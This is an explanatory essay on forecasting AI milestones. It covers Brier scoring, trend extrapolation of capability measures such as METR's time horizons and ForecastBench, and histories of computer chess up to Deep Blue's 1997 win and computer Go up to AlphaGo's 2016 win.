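# Predictable and unpredictable milestones in AI progress: chess, AlphaGo, ChatGPT and after

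## Trends, thresholds and public attention: three things a forecast can be about

People have measured the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) for almost as long as they have built it. They have rated chess programs against one another, counted the pictures a program labels correctly and, more recently, given language models exam questions and programming tasks. Many of these scores have improved fairly steadily for years. But public interest jumped at a few events, including when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, when the program AlphaGo beat a leading Go player in 2016, and when the chatbot ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

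Asking whether an event of this kind was foreseeable can mean asking about a trend, a threshold or public attention. A growing child illustrates the difference. Her parents mark her height on a door frame every birthday, and she grows about six centimetres a year, so they can predict her height a year ahead with a small error. To predict the month in which she will become taller than her mother, they also need the mother's exact height. When an uncle visits for the first time in two years, he exclaims at how tall she is, and the family talks about little else over dinner. His reaction depends partly on her height, but at least as much on when he last saw her and when he happened to travel.

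A *capability trend*, the AI counterpart of the pencil marks, is how a measure of ability, such as a rating or a test score, changes over time. A *threshold milestone* is a yes-or-no event, such as beating the world champion, that occurs when an ability passes a given level. An *attention event* is a short period in which public interest in AI rises sharply. These do not always occur together. The girl may grow taller than her mother in March without anyone noticing, and she need not have grown unusually fast before the uncle's visit in December.

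Crossing a threshold is also weak evidence of a leap in ability. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) found that most famous technical firsts only just succeeded. The first aircraft to cross the Atlantic non-stop took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a whole day to send a message of a few dozen words and failed permanently after three weeks. This makes sense, since people trying to be first sacrifice everything except the one quality needed to reach the milestone. Korzekwa presents the pattern as an impression from case studies, names the first nuclear weapon as a clear exception, and estimates about a 50% chance that at least one of the essay's several claims is mostly wrong.

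### Putting a number on a forecast

Forecasters usually express their view of a yes-or-no event as a probability. "There is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow" is a forecast of this kind, and one day's weather can neither confirm nor refute it. It can still earn a score. The usual one is the Brier score, which squares the distance between the forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

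$$b = (f - o)^2$$

If it rains, the 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it stays dry, it scores 0.7² = 0.49. Lower is better, and a forecaster's record is the average over many questions. Answering 50% to every question scores exactly 0.25, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 would have done better by always answering 50%.

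The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. His version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure. In his example, a forecaster made ten rain forecasts and scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions. Someone who knew that frequency in advance but could not tell one day from another would have forecast 30% every time and scored 0.42. The forecaster's score was lower, and therefore better, because the forecasts distinguished wet days from dry ones.

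A forecaster scored by squared error gets the best expected score by announcing their true belief. Suppose they believe that the event has probability *p* and announce *f*. Their expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*². Its slope with respect to *f* is 2(*f* − *p*), which is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so any other announcement makes the expected score worse. This result depends on the squaring. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds point out in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that if the score were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, anyone who thought an event more likely than not would do best to announce 100%.

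This kind of scoring works well for rain, where a forecaster can collect hundreds of outcomes in a year or two, but AI has had only a handful of famous milestones. Someone who gave one of them a 10% chance before it happened would get a bad score, 0.81, on that question, but we can't tell from one bad score whether the forecaster had poor judgment or the event was unlikely. Evidence about who forecasts AI well therefore has to come mostly from larger sets of more ordinary questions.

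### From a smooth trend to an uncertain date

Trend extrapolation, the simplest way to forecast, fits a line to past measurements and continues it. If an ability grows by a constant percentage instead of a constant amount, the forecaster fits the line to its logarithm, which turns steady doubling into a straight line.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated each AI model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half the time. They timed people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and had the models attempt the same tasks. The time horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to about 110 minutes for o3 (early 2025), doubling roughly every seven months.

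Such a line can be very regular and still leave the date of a milestone wide open. Let the ability today be *A*, let it grow by *b* a year, and let *L* be the level that the milestone requires. The waiting time is

$$T = \frac{L - A}{b}$$

Suppose the forecaster knows *A* and *b* exactly but knows only that *L* lies within a range of width *s*. The earliest and latest possible dates are then *s*/*b* apart. For the child growing six centimetres a year, a three-centimetre range for the mother's height gives a half-year range for the date.

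Suppose a game-playing program gains 40 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates playing strength so that the gap between two players gives their expected score. If observers are unsure, within a range of 100 points, how strong the program must be to beat the champion, the date is uncertain by 100/40 = 2.5 years. Plotting the program's past ratings more carefully will not narrow that range. The same reasoning applies to an ability that doubles every six months. If the level needed is uncertain by a factor of four, or two doublings, the date is uncertain by one year.

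Fast growth therefore makes dates easier to forecast, provided that it continues. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's summary of its own time-horizon research, reports that even if every measured horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the date at which models reach a given task length would move by only about two years. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each.

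An error in the slope, *b*, shifts the forecast date more the further ahead the milestone lies. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. Between o3's 110 minutes and a task of one working month (167 hours) there are about six and a half doublings, which would take 3.0 years at 166 days each and 4.3 years at 240. Kwa and colleagues forecast the one-month horizon for mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They add that this interval leaves out most of their uncertainty, which is about whether the trend will change and whether results on tidy, automatically scored tasks carry over to ordinary work.

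According to METR, fitting the trend only to models from 2024 and 2025 makes the forecast date about two and a half years earlier, a bigger shift than a tenfold measurement error would cause. That fit used only seven models, so nobody could be sure at the time which trend to extrapolate. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks, the long-run doubling time barely changed, from 195.8 days to 196.5, while the estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to about 131.

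Another source of error remains even when the slope is exactly right. Farmer and Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), studied technologies whose costs fall at a roughly constant rate, and argued for treating such a trend as a random walk with drift: each year brings the usual improvement plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. If *y* is the logarithm of the cost, μ the drift (negative when costs fall) and *n* the shock,

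$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \mu + n_{t+1}$$

The shocks accumulate, whereas they would cancel out at the next measurement if the technology kept returning to a fixed line. When they are independent, their typical total grows with the square root of the number of years. The same model suits a rating. If the rating rises by an average of 40 points a year and a typical yearly shock is 20 points, the typical error after four years is about 40 points, which adds about a year of uncertainty to the forecast date.

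The Forecasting Research Institute has published a calculation of this type for AI forecasting. Its ongoing test, ForecastBench, compares the probabilities that AI systems give to future events with those of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the best system trailed the superforecasters by 0.017 Brier points and that the best systems had improved by 0.015 points in a year. At that rate, the gap would close in a little over a year. The institute's fitted line reached parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. The institute's earlier *How well can large language models predict the future?* had also estimated late 2026, based on an improvement rate of 0.016 points a year.

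The extrapolated date also depended on the choice of scale. When Kučinskas and colleagues replaced the Brier score with a measure based on its square root, the date moved from March to May 2027, with no new evidence about anyone's ability. The date moved because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. They had no strong reason to prefer either scale.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. That was four to ten months earlier than each of the central estimates but within all of the stated intervals, which is a good result for a straight line drawn through a couple of years of data.

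Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* disputes that the line has been crossed. It objects that the superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while the AI systems now answer different ones, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. It also cites a second ForecastBench leaderboard on which superforecasters ranked first. Good Judgment has a stake in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' work, but the objection is fair. Here *L* is the performance of a particular group of people on questions they never saw, so it can be disputed after the event as well as before.

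Attention events are harder to forecast because the formula needs a level *L* on the same scale as the trend, and there may be none. The public need not start to care about AI at any particular rating or test score, since people may respond to whether a system is free, easy to try or in the news that week. If there is no such level, a forecaster who knows the whole capability trend in advance still can't use the formula to predict when the event will happen.

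### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, measures how far an event departed from its trend in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, until a new development took it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the *discontinuity* is 95 years. Because the gain is divided by the old rate, the same gain produces a smaller discontinuity on a fast trend than on a slow one.

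Because AI Impacts subtracts the elapsed time, it records no discontinuity when a measure doesn't change for a century and then makes the whole century's expected progress at once. Measures that start from zero need separate treatment, because the first scooter ever built would count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of scooters.

Large breaks from a trend are uncommon, even where people look for them. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examined 38 trends, picked largely because someone suspected a jump, and found ten events that had produced a large and robust one. The group calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. A robust jump is a clear break with a well-established trend rather than a stray point in noisy data.

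This measure has two limitations when applied to AI. The size of a jump depends on the researcher's judgment about which past trend to continue. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that was already bending sharply upward. The ten-year cut-off is also coarse for a field in which people want forecasts one or two years ahead. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports a 2007 jump in the rating of the best chess program equal to a little over five years of earlier progress. That is too small to count as substantial, though anyone who had extrapolated the ratings to 2007 would have been badly wrong.

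## Computer chess, 1957 to 1997: a steady trend and a famous match

Chess has one of the longest records of an AI ability measured on a single scale. Programs that could play a complete game appeared around 1957 and played like beginners. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York. Programs' ratings rose steadily between those dates. In 1986 the chess master David Levy drew a line through the ratings that reached the champion's level in the 1990s, but he and many other experts expected a much longer wait.

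### How a chess program chooses a move

A chess program of this era had two main parts, a search and an evaluation. The search lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to some depth. One move by one side is a *ply*. At the last ply, the evaluation scores each position, typically counting 1 for a pawn, a little over 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and about 9 for a queen, with adjustments for factors such as king safety. The program then works backwards from these scores to choose its move, assuming that it will always pick the option with the highest score and its opponent the one with the lowest. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

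A typical position offers about 38 moves, according to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), so each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 38. Alpha-beta pruning reduces this multiplier. Suppose the program has found that move A keeps the game level, and the first reply it examines to move B wins the program's queen for nothing. It can drop B without examining the other replies, because B is already worse than A. If the program tries good moves first, pruning cuts the multiplier to about six, the square root of 38.

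That multiplier explains why faster computers played better chess. A machine that is six times as fast can search one ply deeper in the same time. In the 1970s the programmer Ken Thompson had versions of his program Belle play one another at different depths, and each extra ply added about 200 rating points. Together, these figures imply that making a machine *k* times as fast adds roughly

$$\Delta R = 200 \times \frac{\log k}{\log 6}$$

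points, or 77 for each doubling. Computer speeds were growing exponentially, and the logarithm turns exponential growth in speed into a straight line in rating.

A program that stops searching at a fixed depth makes odd mistakes. If the last move it examines is a capture, it counts the captured piece and misses the recapture. It may also give away pawns to delay an unavoidable loss past the end of its search. Programmers therefore extended the search wherever an exchange of pieces was under way. Deep Thought, the machine that Feng-hsiung Hsu and other graduate students built at Carnegie Mellon University, also searched further along lines in which one side had only one good reply.

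Deep Blue, the successor to Deep Thought, mainly added hardware. Hsu had begun in 1985 with a single chip that generated chess moves ten times as fast as the 64 chips of Hitech, a rival machine. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second. IBM hired several members of the team, and by 1997 the machine had 512 chess chips spread over a 32-node computer and examined about 200 million positions a second, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997). That was twice its speed the year before. IBM had also employed a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, full-time to improve the machine's chess knowledge, and Schaeffer and Plaat thought the biggest advances were, however, in how it evaluated positions.

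### Forty years of ratings

In the Elo system, which the World Chess Federation adopted around 1970, a player rated *x* points above the opponent should score on average

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-x/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Equal players expect 0.5, and a lead of 200 points gives 0.76. Players gain points when they score more than the formula predicts and lose points when they score less. As Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, notes, players use "master" for ratings from 2200, and a grandmaster needs 2500. Kasparov stood at 2820 before the 1997 match.

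The ratings of the best chess machines rose from about 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year, according to a chart in *Robot* (Moravec, 1998). The early figures are uncertain because nobody rated those programs in regular tournaments, but *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) used several other records and also found a gain of around 50 points a year over four decades.

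Moravec credits the rise especially to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. By the formula above, that increase is worth nine plies, or 1,800 points, which is nearly the whole climb. This calculation overstates the contribution of hardware. It leaves almost nothing for better programming, but Grace found large differences between old and new programs on identical hardware, and Thompson's later experiments showed that the gain per ply shrinks at greater depths. Grace estimates that hardware accounted for roughly half of the progress.

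AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for discontinuities in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings from 1984 to 2018 and found none equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The largest jump was the one in the late 2000s mentioned earlier, which the study dates to 2008 and puts at four years of progress. Part of it came from the testers' switch to faster computers. The ratings can't show whether Deep Blue was a jump, because they compare programs on standard hardware and Deep Blue used custom chips.

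Other figures suggest that Deep Blue was roughly where the trend would have put it. Deep Thought had a US rating of 2552 in 1990, and estimates for Deep Blue in 1997 run from about 2700 to 2850, a gain of 21 to 43 points a year. Levy told Newborn (2006), in *Oral History of David Levy*, that US ratings ran about 150 points above international ones. Correcting for that raises the gain to between 43 and 64 points a year, and the usual figure of 50 falls within that range.

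### Forecasts of a machine champion

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* reprints the passage. They had hardly any trend to extrapolate, because the first complete chess programs had only just appeared. No program played at the level of an average tournament player until 1966.

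Levy's involvement began with another forecast that proved too optimistic. At a party in Edinburgh in August 1968, he beat John McCarthy, another founder of the field, at chess. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy, who earned £895 a year, bet him £500 that none would, and the researcher Donald Michie took on half of McCarthy's stake. Others joined later, and the stakes reached £1,250. Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating the leading program 3½–1½. He finally lost in 1989, when Deep Thought beat him 4–0, the score he had predicted.

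Levy's longer-range views changed sharply. In 1973 he thought that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. By 1979 he was sure that a computer would become a "terrifyingly good world champion", as he said in an interview reprinted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*. In *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, Levy (1986) fitted a straight line to the ratings that programs had achieved against people.

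Accounts differ on the year in which that line reached the champion's level. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an exchange on an internet chess forum, gives 1994, taken from a 1991 book by Levy and Monty Newborn. In 2005, Levy remembered the answer as 1997 and called it "spot on". The 1993 account is safer to rely on because it was written before anyone knew the right answer.

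The same book reported a survey of 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton. Their average answer, leaving out anyone who said "never", was 2005, and the median was about 2000.

| Made in | Forecaster | When a machine would beat the champion | Distance from 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Simon and Newell | By 1968 | 29 years early |
| 1986 | Levy's fitted line | 1994 | 3 years early |
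| 1989 | Hsu, builder of Deep Thought | 1994 | 3 years early |
| 1989 | Edmonton survey, median | About 2000 | 3 years late |
| 1989 | Edmonton survey, mean | 2005 | 8 years late |
| 1989 | Levy's own answer | 2014 | 17 years late |
| 1990 | Hsu and colleagues | Perhaps as soon as 1992 | 5 years early |
| 1993 | Robert Hyatt, author of Cray Blitz | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years late |

The oddest entry is Levy's own prediction in 1989, which was twenty years later than the date his trend line gave. He later said he had doubted Deep Blue in 1997 because for years he had heard people predict faster progress than came, and the same reason may explain his 1989 answer. He had good grounds for caution after winning money from optimists for two decades, but his line already included the slow progress of those decades, so he was discounting for it twice.

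Hyatt, whose program Cray Blitz had been world computer champion, had answered 2000 in 1989. By 1993 he had spent a couple of years on how a program should judge whether an isolated passed pawn will win the game or get captured. The work persuaded him that programs lacked the chess knowledge to beat someone like Kasparov, and he made his forecast at least a decade later. He was probably right about the pawn, but he wrongly assumed that programmers had to solve this problem before a machine could win. Hans Berliner, who built Hitech, and his colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 1990, after extensive experiments in which programs played themselves.

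Hsu's team relied on speed instead. They planned a machine a thousand times as fast as Deep Thought and expected it to gain about 800 points and reach 3400. This was a plain extrapolation, since the speed formula gives 770 points for a thousandfold increase. The winning machine came five years later than they had hoped and ran at a fifth of the planned speed. By the formula, even that speed should have added over 600 points to Deep Thought's performance level of about 2600, but it added perhaps 100 to 250. The team was still right to forecast victory, because beating Kasparov required a rating far below 3400.

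Forecasters could therefore use two trends, rating against speed and rating against time. Levy (1997), in *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess*, compared both when he looked back at who had been nearly right. On the figures above, rating against time was the better guide. It already included better programming and shrinking returns to depth, so a forecaster didn't have to estimate either one. Levy's 1986 line was off by three years for an event eleven years away. At 50 points a year, that is an error of 150 points, smaller than the remaining uncertainty in Deep Blue's own rating.

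Forecasters who worked without a trend line made worse predictions at the extremes. Winter's *Chess and Computers* quotes a prediction from a 1963 book that humans would keep the title for centuries. In 1989 Kasparov called the idea of a computer champion "ridiculous". The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* reports that a panel of experts in 1984 couldn't agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player.

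### The matches of 1996 and 1997

Some people who answered Whitley's question in 1993 asked whether "defeat" meant a game or a match. One guessed 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. Another thought the match would never happen, because no champion would agree to play once machines had become strong enough to win. This worry was reasonable, since a match required a willing champion and someone to pay him.

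IBM paid for the first match, which was held in Philadelphia in February 1996 and had a prize fund of $500,000. Deep Blue won the opening game, the first time a reigning champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. Kasparov then won three games and drew two to win the match 4–2. Levy guessed that the machine was still 150 to 200 rating points weaker than Kasparov.

Most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six in the rematch in May 1997. He won the first game. In the second, Deep Blue outplayed him in a slow manoeuvring game, a type computers usually handled badly, and he resigned. Spectators on the internet soon found that he could have forced a draw in the final position. The next three games were drawn. In the sixth, he apparently played two familiar opening moves in the wrong order and lost in 19 moves, giving Deep Blue the match by 3½–2½.

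The match would have ended 3–3 if Kasparov had found the draw in the second game and nothing else had changed. He hinted that a human had helped the machine, but Chabris reports in *Brave New Chess World* that the appeals committee and nearly all independent observers found no basis for this.

Experts disagreed about how strong Deep Blue was. Schaeffer and Plaat believed that Kasparov had played better chess. Levy ranked Deep Blue among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. Regan later estimated both sides' ratings from the quality of their moves and got 2850 ± 190 for Deep Blue and 2585 ± 260 for Kasparov. This method measures how closely the moves agree with a later chess program's choices, which probably favors a computer. It also gives Deep Blue a slightly higher rating for its 1996 loss than for its 1997 win. That difference is well within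 the margin of error, so the ratings are not good evidence that Deep Blue played better in 1997.

### How much luck six games hold

The Elo formula shows how little a six-game match can settle. A player who is 50 points weaker has an expected score of 0.43 per game. Ignore draws, so that this is also the chance *p* of winning each game. Winning the match outright takes at least four wins:

$$P = 15p^4(1-p)^2 + 6p^5(1-p) + p^6 \approx 0.22$$

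The weaker player therefore wins the match outright about 22% of the time. The chance is still about 21% if half the games are drawn, as in 1997, and the expected score stays the same. Assuming no draws, it would take about 190 games to show that a 50-point gap is real by the usual standard of two standard errors. Regan counts only a few hundred games between leading machines and humans under tournament conditions in forty years.

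This luck also makes the date of the first win harder to predict. Suppose a program starts 150 points below the champion (close to Levy's guess for 1996), gains exactly 50 points a year, and plays one six-game match a year.

| Match | Program's rating against the champion's | Chance of winning this match | Chance of having won at least one match |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | −150 | 7% | 7% |
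| Second year | −100 | 13% | 19% |
| Third year | −50 | 22% | 37% |
| Fourth year | Equal | 34% | 58% |
| Fifth year | +50 | 49% | 79% |

Even though the forecaster in this example knows the trend perfectly, no single year has much more than a one-in-five chance of bringing the first win. Uncertainty about the level required to win makes the date even harder to predict. Deep Blue won in the second year, which was early by this estimate but not extremely unlikely.

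On 10 May 1997, the day before the last game, the computer scientist Joseph Traub noted that the improvement in machine chess had led people to predict a machine champion by the late 1990s, and asked whether 1997 would be the year. Farber forwarded his message to a mailing list (*Deep Blue*, 1997). The match was tied at 2½–2½. The trend was enough to predict the right decade, but not the winner of the last game.

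### The reaction in 1997

IBM had prepared a press room for 90 people but eventually accredited more than 300. Five of the six games sold out a 500-seat auditorium, although the audience could watch the players only on screens. *Newsweek* put the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand", and television comedians joked about what Deep Blue still couldn't do. Chabris estimated that the coverage reached hundreds of millions of people worldwide.

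Schaeffer and Plaat report that the press took Kasparov's win in the first game calmly, and that the heavy coverage came after he lost the second. Deep Blue had not become a stronger player overnight, so the attention was a response to the result rather than to the machine's ability. The result was a surprise because Kasparov had just beaten Deep Blue three times in a row, counting the end of the 1996 match, and was strongly expected to win again.

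IBM also played a large part in creating the event. It estimated that the 1996 match had brought it $250 million worth of free publicity, and it raised the prize fund to $1.1 million for the 1997 rematch. It was both the sponsor and one of the two contestants, so it also paid the match officials. It estimated the publicity from the rematch at $500 million, and its share price rose by more than $10 to a record. Nobody could have predicted the date of the event from a chart of ratings, because it depended on IBM's budget and its contract with Kasparov.

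Researchers were less enthusiastic. Schaeffer and Plaat called the win a milestone, but a small one compared with the real-world problems AI had yet to solve. *AI as Sport* (1997), McCarthy's review in *Science* of a book about the 1996 match, described the victory as the result of 22 years of engineering and a major sporting event. McCarthy took the enormous amount of computing it required as a sign of how poorly people understood intelligence.

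It is harder to say how quickly the public lost interest, because there are few good measurements from those years. Kasparov asked for a ten-game rematch that autumn, but IBM retired the machine. He later played matches against other programs, drawing two in 2003. In June 2005 a machine called Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's leading players, 5½–½, and Levy suggested that programs might soon have to start a pawn down to keep the contest interesting.

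The best program's rating did not pass the highest human rating until 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). That year Rybka reached 2902, against Kasparov's record of 2851. The comparison is approximate, because programs on the Swedish list earn their ratings mostly against one another. If it is roughly right, the main public argument about machines overtaking people at chess, in 1997, came nine years before the ratings crossed.

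## Computer Go up to AlphaGo: how far ahead of the trend the 2016 win was

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Go programs were still weak when Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess. In the 1990s the best programs could beat strong teenagers only with a head start of ten or more stones. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history, by four games to one. AlphaGo was further ahead of its trend than Deep Blue had been, but the common claim that it came a decade early is true only for some ways of extrapolating the trend.

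### Why chess methods failed at Go

Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards for strong players. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. When two amateurs are three ranks apart, the weaker one usually starts with about three free moves, called handicap stones, to make the game even.

Search and evaluation, the two parts of the method that worked in chess, both ran into trouble in Go. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, while the figures for Go are about 250 and 150, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), DeepMind's technical account of AlphaGo. Even with good pruning, searching one ply (one player's move) deeper takes about sixteen times the work in Go, compared with six times in chess. A computer a thousand times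 as fast could search almost four plies deeper in chess, but only two and a half in Go.

Evaluating positions was the worse problem. A chess program can get a useful first guess at who is ahead by counting pieces. Go stones are all alike, and the value of a group depends on whether the opponent can eventually surround and capture it, which a single stone played dozens of moves later may decide. GnuGo, one of the better programs of this older type, reached 5 kyu, the level of an average club player.

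Grace found that Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades, but unevenly. In the Ing Challenge, a contest against young players training to be professionals, the record handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and didn't change over another three-year period. The contest recorded progress only in steps of two stones, which slightly exaggerates the unevenness.

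### Judging a position by playing it out

In 2006 the French researcher Rémi Coulom published Monte Carlo tree search, a method that largely avoids the evaluation problem. To judge a position, the program plays the game out to the end with fast, partly random moves and checks who won, which is easy for a computer once a game of Go is finished. A single playout, or *rollout*, is almost no evidence of who is ahead, but if Black wins 600 out of 1,000, Black is probably ahead.

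The program builds a tree of positions. It starts each simulation at the current position and follows the moves that have done best so far, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position and runs a rollout from there. It then updates the win count of every move on the path. After thousands of repetitions, most simulations pass through the promising moves, and the program plays the move it has tried most often.

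This method took Go programs from club level to strong amateur level. In DeepMind's tests, GnuGo had an Elo rating of 431, while the leading programs, Zen and Coulom's Crazy Stone, had 1,888 and 1,929. Both commercial programs had reached 6 dan on KGS, an internet Go server, ten ranks above GnuGo. Zen's rank there rose by close to one dan a year between 2009 and 2013, according to Grace. But rollouts often misjudge a position, because players choosing moves at random miss the exact sequence that saves or kills a group.

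### What AlphaGo added

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks, programs with millions of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. According to Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), the policy network proposes likely moves, so the search considers fewer options at each turn. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search doesn't have to look as many moves ahead.

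DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on KGS. The network predicted 57% of moves correctly in positions it had not been trained on, against 44.4% for the best earlier network from another group. The team also trained a much cruder predictor for use in rollouts. It was right only 24% of the time, but it took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

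A network that imitates people well won't necessarily win, so DeepMind had the policy network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to make moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The improved network beat the original in over 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a 2-dan program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

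Silver and colleagues trained the value network last. Training it on complete human games failed because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games instead of learning to judge positions. They instead generated 30 million games of self-play and used one position from each. The resulting value network was almost as accurate as rollouts played with the improved policy network and needed 15,000 times less computation.

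During a game, the search picks the move *a* in position *s* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here *Q* is the average result of past simulations through that move, *P* is the probability that the policy network gives it, and *N* is the number of visits so far. If the policy network gives a move a 40% probability, its bonus is proportional to 0.4 before any visits, 0.2 after one visit and 0.04 after nine. The network's probability therefore has the most influence at first, and the search results matter more later. At the end of each path, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate and the outcome of one fast rollout, with equal weight.

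DeepMind tested AlphaGo with parts removed to measure how much each contributed. With rollouts alone, its rating was 1,457, well below Crazy Stone's. Adding the policy network raised it to 2,416, and adding the value network as well raised it to 2,890. Move-predicting networks like the policy network were already public knowledge. According to a University of Alberta timeline, papers on them came out in December 2014 and February 2015, from DeepMind and independently from the University of Edinburgh. A well-read outsider could have expected someone to combine such a network with tree search, and that combination accounts for about half of the single-machine AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone.

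In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the European champion, in private in London. It won the formal match 5–0 and a set of faster informal games 3–2. DeepMind kept the result secret until 27 January 2016.

### What forecasters had expected

Silver and colleagues wrote that experts had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away, citing sources from 2000, 2002 and 2014. Anyone who predicted that in 2002 was right, so only the 2014 source, an article in *Wired*, supports the idea that AlphaGo came ten years earlier than expected. In that article, Rémi Coulom, who knew the subject well as the author of the Go program Crazy Stone, said a win might take another ten years.

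Other forecasts gave shorter timelines. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), an essay published the day before the Lee match, collects several. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength and found that programs would pass the best humans in four years. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said it would take five years at most. At a meeting of game-AI specialists at about the same time, people generally agreed that Google or another large company could speed up progress with a concerted effort.

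Yamashita's forecast was off by a year, about as accurate as Levy's line for chess, but he was partly lucky. Progress on KGS slowed after 2011, so if he had refitted his line in early 2015, he would probably have predicted a later date, further from the right answer. His original forecast was close because AlphaGo's jump roughly offset the slowdown. The forecast from the specialists' meeting had no date, but it now looks the most perceptive because it identified the condition that changed the trend.

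Go programs had also begun to improve faster before anyone outside DeepMind knew about the Fan Hui match. One or two researchers at Facebook had built darkforest, a program based on a neural network. Its best version reached a solid 5 dan, two or three ranks higher than a few months earlier. An experimental version of Zen, reportedly with neural networks added, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016.

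### How many years early

The ratings in DeepMind's paper allow a rough test of the decade claim. In October 2015, Crazy Stone was rated 1,929 and Fan Hui 2,908. Brundage put Lee's rating at around 3,500. DeepMind equates one amateur rank with about 230 points, so Zen's improvement of one dan a year equals about 230 points a year. The table shows when programs would have matched each player at that rate and at two slower ones.

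| Points gained per year | Where the rate comes from | Fan Hui's level | Lee Sedol's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | Zen, 2009–2013 | 2020 | 2022 |
| 166 | From GnuGo to Crazy Stone, taken as 2006–2015 | 2021 | 2025 |
| 115 | Half of Zen's rate, to allow for the slowdown | 2024 | 2029 |

On these figures, AlphaGo beat a professional four to nine years early and beat Lee six to thirteen years early. A decade is therefore too long for the first win, which is the one Silver and colleagues were describing, but it is possible for the win over Lee if the slowdown would have continued.

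Measuring progress in handicap stones rather than rating points gives an earlier date. Crazy Stone beat a 9-dan professional in 2014 with a four-stone handicap. At one stone a year, programs would have been ready for an even game in 2018, only two years after the Lee match, though a single win is weak evidence. A program that gains one stone every year also gains more rating points each year than the year before, because a stone is worth more points to a stronger player. In DeepMind's tests, a four-stone handicap raised Pachi's rating by 458 points and that of Crazy Stone, a stronger program, by 597.

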